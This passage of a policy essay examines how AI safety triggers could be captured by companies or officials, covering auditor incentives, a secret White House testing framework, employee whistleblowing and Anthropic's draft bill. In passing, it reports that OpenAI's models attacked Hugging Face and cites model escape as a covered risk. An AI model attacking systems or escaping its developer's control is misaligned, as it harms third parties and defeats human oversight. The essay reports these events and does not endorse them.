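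Rivals could still cancel the gain by hurrying in response. In the example, the gain disappears if stopping one company raises the risk at each of the other three from 5% to about 6.6%. That could happen if the regulator halted the most careful company and the rest saw a chance to take the lead. The calculation supports restricting whichever company has a system near the threshold and applying the same rule to each competitor that reaches it.

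The leading company will often be the only one able to create a new danger of this kind, so restricting that company is more effective when its rivals are a few months behind. Researchers could use those months to study the system under close supervision, and regulators could require the followers to adopt whatever controls worked. Unlike a restriction against misuse, this one shouldn't lapse when a rival catches up, because the rival is then a second source of danger. The restriction becomes much harder to maintain once someone publishes an open model at the same level, because anyone with enough computers could then run the system without supervision.

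## Who could bend a trigger in their own favour?

The compromise also depends on officials, testers and companies applying the rule honestly. A single test result could cost a company billions of dollars or put it behind its rivals, so many people will want a say in who runs the test, what it measures and what happens as a result.

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator is bent to serve those it should restrain, or another private or political interest. It doesn't require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is prone to it: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise how little they know ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

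### Influence is easier to prove than harm

To show capture, a critic has to show that an interest group changed a rule and that the change left the public worse off. Researchers have found much more evidence of influence than of harm. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies changed their final rules to suit businesses, but not to suit other commenters. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since a business often knows why a draft won't work.

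The evidence on AI is thinner. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In 15 of the interviews, the expert named agenda-setting (steering which problems officials think about) as a channel of industry influence. The experts worried mostly about capture that leaves AI with no rules, weak rules or rules that favour some goals over others. These are informed opinions, and the study didn't try to measure harm to the public.

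The review period in President Trump's executive order of June 2026 was cut from 90 days to 30, which Politico called an industry victory, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Company sources had already said in Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". So companies had access to the White House and a motive to seek lighter rules, and the outcome suited them. But the shorter period harms the public only if testers need more than 30 days, and nobody has shown that they do.

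### Who gains at each step

People can bend a trigger at any point from the first draft to the latest amendment, and different people gain from different distortions.

| Step | Line too high, or step too lenient | Line too low, or step too strict | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | Developers whose models would fall just below it | Large companies that can afford to comply when small rivals can't; professions that AI threatens | Companies with good lawyers; officials who want a free hand |
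| Running the test | The developer; an auditor who wants to be hired again | Rivals; firms that sell evaluations | Whoever picks the auditor |
| Declaring the result | A developer facing a pause; a government that wants its own companies to lead | Rivals; a developer that wants to advertise its model's power | The official who declares it |
| Choosing the response | The restricted company and its customers | Competitors whose models stay on sale | Officials who want concessions |
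| Revising the rule | Companies that the old line no longer catches | Companies that have already paid to comply | Anyone the present rule suits |

Some interest groups favour strict rules, but people who look for capture tend to look for leniency and miss them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from education, health care, finance, law and the media, because AI threatens their incomes. A threshold for "unsafe professional advice", for example, could do more to protect lawyers' fees than to protect their clients.

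Even the developer may sometimes want an alarming result. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* says that frontier companies have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", and concludes that the government needs to be able to test models itself. This incentive conflicts with the one described earlier, to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. Which is stronger probably depends on what happens after a threshold is crossed. A company may welcome a finding that its model is formidable if it leads only to a filter and press coverage.

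### The testing framework that only some companies have seen

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework for the June order's voluntary testing scheme on time, but it wouldn't disclose the contents. The framework is not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that officials previewed it for a select group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

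On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. They accept that the government may have to withhold some portions for national security, but they want the standards, requirements, structure and operating details made public. They argue that a framework shared only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

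The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

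The unequal access is well documented. Outsiders can't tell whether it has led to a lenient or unfair threshold, because they can't see the threshold. If a powerful model escaped the scheme, they wouldn't know whether the model fell below the threshold or whether the NSA's director, who both sets and applies it, had interpreted it generously.

Officials have reasons for secrecy. Developers can train a model to do well or badly on a test they know, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the government would interest hackers. These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but not the whole scheme. School examiners publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the paper secret until the exam. A government could likewise publish which ability it tests, how it scores the results, where the threshold lies and who may appeal. It could keep the tasks secret, replace them regularly and publish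 the old ones so that researchers can look for mistakes. A few outside experts with security clearance could check the current set. This would cost more than reusing one test, and testers already struggle to write tasks hard enough for the newest models.

The present arrangement may have the drawbacks of both openness and secrecy. If the companies' preview included the thresholds, the developers with the most to gain can prepare for the test, while independent researchers can't check the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compares this with banking, where outside auditors need to know how the rules define a violation.

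### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (some reports list xAI instead) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord with the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, let outsiders assess them, and have an independent board committee review progress. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

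On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for auditors to finish any work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover, and that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

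Each company hires its own auditors, and although the accord contains no trigger, a later law could easily rely on those same auditors to say when a model has crossed a threshold.

Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a client and expects to keep the contract for five years, unless it reports something the client dislikes. An honest unfavourable report then costs it $15 million. If a false clean report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $100 million in lost business, the false report costs only $5 million on average.

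Letting companies choose their auditors can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has an 85% chance of noticing that a model is dangerous. A company with a dangerous model then has a 15% chance of getting a mistaken clean report if it hires one auditor. If it quietly hires three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to about 39%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. A law could prevent this by making companies register every evaluation before it starts and disclose all the results.

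An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides rare evidence of both the harm and a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

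The economists changed several things at once, so we can't credit the results to random assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model could help a terrorist. Only a few organisations have the skill to make that judgement, so a regulator would often have to assign the same ones, and their staff might then hope for a job or a grant from a company they test. Still, a common fund that all frontier developers pay into would be simple to set up, and it would remove the most direct reason to please a client.

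### Can employees warn anyone?

Employees see more of a company than an auditor, who relies on what the company shows them, and they often see it sooner. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models attacked Hugging Face in July.

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a letter to the company's safety bodies on 8 October, they denied mishandling sensitive information and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working across companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believed the three lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's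 near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including outside safety auditors. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information it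 thinks the researchers mishandled, and that no known outside review has tested either account.

The dispute may never be settled in public. A company needs to protect some secrets, including the details of a serious security failure, and an employee can be both a sincere critic and careless with documents. But other employees must decide what to tell an outside evaluator without knowing what the three employees did wrong, and the cautious choice is to say less. A trigger that relies on that evaluator could therefore work less well even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

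The law could remove some of this uncertainty by stating in advance what staff may report and to whom. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people with the relevant authority inside the company about a catastrophic danger. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. A law with a trigger could also protect staff who give the appointed auditor any information about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it could provide a secure channel so that they have an option besides staying silent or going to the press.

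Protecting employees who report concealment makes it riskier, but won't always make disclosure the less expensive choice. In the earlier invented example, if employ reports raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of staying silent would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion. The company would then accept a $4 billion restriction, but would still stay silent to avoid a $10 billion pause.

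### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been pitching to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the procedure:

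1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the company and its models. The company may pay them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk tells the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. The department may then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency may suspend it.

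Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects to nearly every step. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require licences. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, but would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the text doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model running. The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI, and only Congress could tighten the rules, because the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

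The word "imminent" may raise the line the most. If judges read the bill as requiring danger to be more likely than not, they would wait until its probability passed 50%, compared with 4.8% in the earlier example, where a missed danger was 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

Anthropic had a more respectable reason for wanting a court involved. In June it had lost two models for 18 days because of a letter that gave no reasons, and its bill would prevent that from happening again. Hashim himself sees the bill as the work of a company that a capricious government has targeted. He also says it has good provisions on company security and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflects proposals the company has promoted openly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

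The draft is therefore clear evidence of attempted influence, but it is evidence of harm only if Congress adopts something like it. Lawmakers could adopt parts of it. Requiring written evidence and a judge would be sensible whoever proposed it, at least for a long halt. But it is hard to see why a legislator with no ties to the industry would want evaluators to certify themselves, or a judge to weigh the harm on only one side.

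### A government with a grudge

Officials can also bend a trigger by reading it strictly for a company they dislike. The main example is again Anthropic, which the Pentagon labelled a "supply chain risk". LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* records that Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction in the dispute on 26 March. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration kept defending the label in court while other officials worked to give more government agencies access to Anthropic's Mythos.

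The government's conduct undercut the "supply chain risk" label, because agencies don't usually seek more access to a supplier that endangers them. The phrase is vague enough to let an official pick the target first and find the evidence later. The June order raised the same suspicion, though its motive remains disputed. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, also warned that the testing scheme could invite political abuse because it helps decide who gets early access to models.

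Officials make the opposite accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). He argued that alarming talk leads to rules that burden startups. Anthropic has promoted state laws, but the charge is a poor fit for those in force or due to take effect, because they place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

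A published numerical threshold would limit both kinds of abuse. An official who restricted one company's model at a score of 70 would have to explain why a rival's model at 75 was still on sale. But the score has to come from a tester who can displease the government without being punished for it. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office. Nobody has shown that this changed a test result. A tester with a fixed term, a separate budget and a duty to publish results would be better protected from such requests.

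### Should the rule apply itself?

One remedy for pressure on officials is to have the restriction start automatically when a result crosses the threshold, unless a named official waives it and publishes the reasons. A company could then no longer avoid the restriction just by getting officials to delay, as it can under a discretionary rule. It would need an official to sign a waiver that journalists, rivals and courts can read.

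An automatic rule also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a test wrongly flags any model that knows a lot of medicine, and developers release 20 such models in a year. An attentive official would notice the pattern after two or three, but the rule would restrict all 20. The waiver is meant for such cases, but officials could also use it to favour particular companies, as with sandbox waivers. To limit this, a waiver could expire after 90 days and apply to every model that the same flaw affects, so that an official couldn't exempt one company and leave its competitors restricted.

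Using several indicators makes both capture and error less likely, depending on how the law combines them. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being able to spoil any one indicator, for example by leaning on the people who run it. Each indicator also wrongly flags 10% of harmless models but catches every dangerous one if nobody has spoiled it. If the indicators are independent, the results are these:

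| The restriction starts if | Chance that the company can block it | False alarms among harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| The only indicator crosses its threshold | 20% | 10% |
| Any of three does | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three do | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three do | 48.8% | 0.1% |

A trigger that requires two out of three indicators is harder to manipulate than one that relies on a single indicator, because someone would have to distort two of them either to set off the restriction or to block it. If all three were required, the company could block the restriction by distorting any one of them. The two-out-of-three rule loses its advantage if all three indicators depend on the company's own records. A better set would combine a government laboratory's test, a data centre's figures on computing use and reports from staff who are protected from retaliation.

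### Who asks for the rule to be updated?

Even a well-designed threshold goes out of date. In comments on a draft of the California report on frontier AI, LawAI warned that a threshold can become too broad, too narrow or both at once, and that legislators will probably leave out ways to update it unless somebody pushes for them. Updates that depend on complaints will tend to loosen the rule, because companies that are wrongly covered have a reason to complain, while those that are wrongly left out may prefer to keep quiet. The public they endanger may never hear of the problem.

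Companies can also change what a rule means without changing its text. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) warns that AI policy is open to "legal endogeneity", in which the routines firms adopt to comply with a law come to define what the law requires. The state laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks seem especially vulnerable. After a few years, a court deciding whether a safeguard is adequate may simply look at what the largest companies do. The paper recommends that legislators set standards with academics, civil society and industry instead of leaving them to companies.

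An independent panel could propose a new trigger threshold every year, with reasons, and the proposal could take effect unless the legislature rejected it. Legislators would then have to vote openly to keep an obsolete threshold. Lobbyists would target the panel too, so its members would need to disclose their funding and stay out of the industry for some time after serving.

### Would licensing or no regulation be safer?

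Permanent licensing gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure than a trigger does. If five companies each release six models a year, the agency makes 30 decisions, and it could use any of them to reward a friend or delay a rival. Established companies already know what the agency likes, while a newcomer has to learn it as its product waits. But an agency that examines models all year builds expertise, and no single decision matters very much. A trigger may go uncrossed for years and then put billions of dollars at stake in one week, when a regulator with little practice would have to rely on the company to explain the result.

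Companies can still influence government when there is no regulator. The AI Action Plan that the White House published in 2025 was largely deregulatory. The directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opposed it and alleged that it was "written by Big Tech interests". Leaving an industry alone can also serve its interests, and this was among the outcomes that most worried Wei's interviewees. The American government also intervened in AI in 2026 without a federal statute. Officials negotiated privately with the largest developers, showed some of them an unpublished framework and shut down two models by letter. Startups and consumer groups had no hearing to attend and no text to challenge.

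A trigger with a published threshold, an assigned tester and reviewable waivers would leave less room for private bargaining than either alternative, except in the weeks around a disputed result. A trigger that lets the government act when a model becomes "too dangerous", with no further definition, would be worse than licensing, because officials would have just as much discretion and companies would have no application procedure to hold them to.
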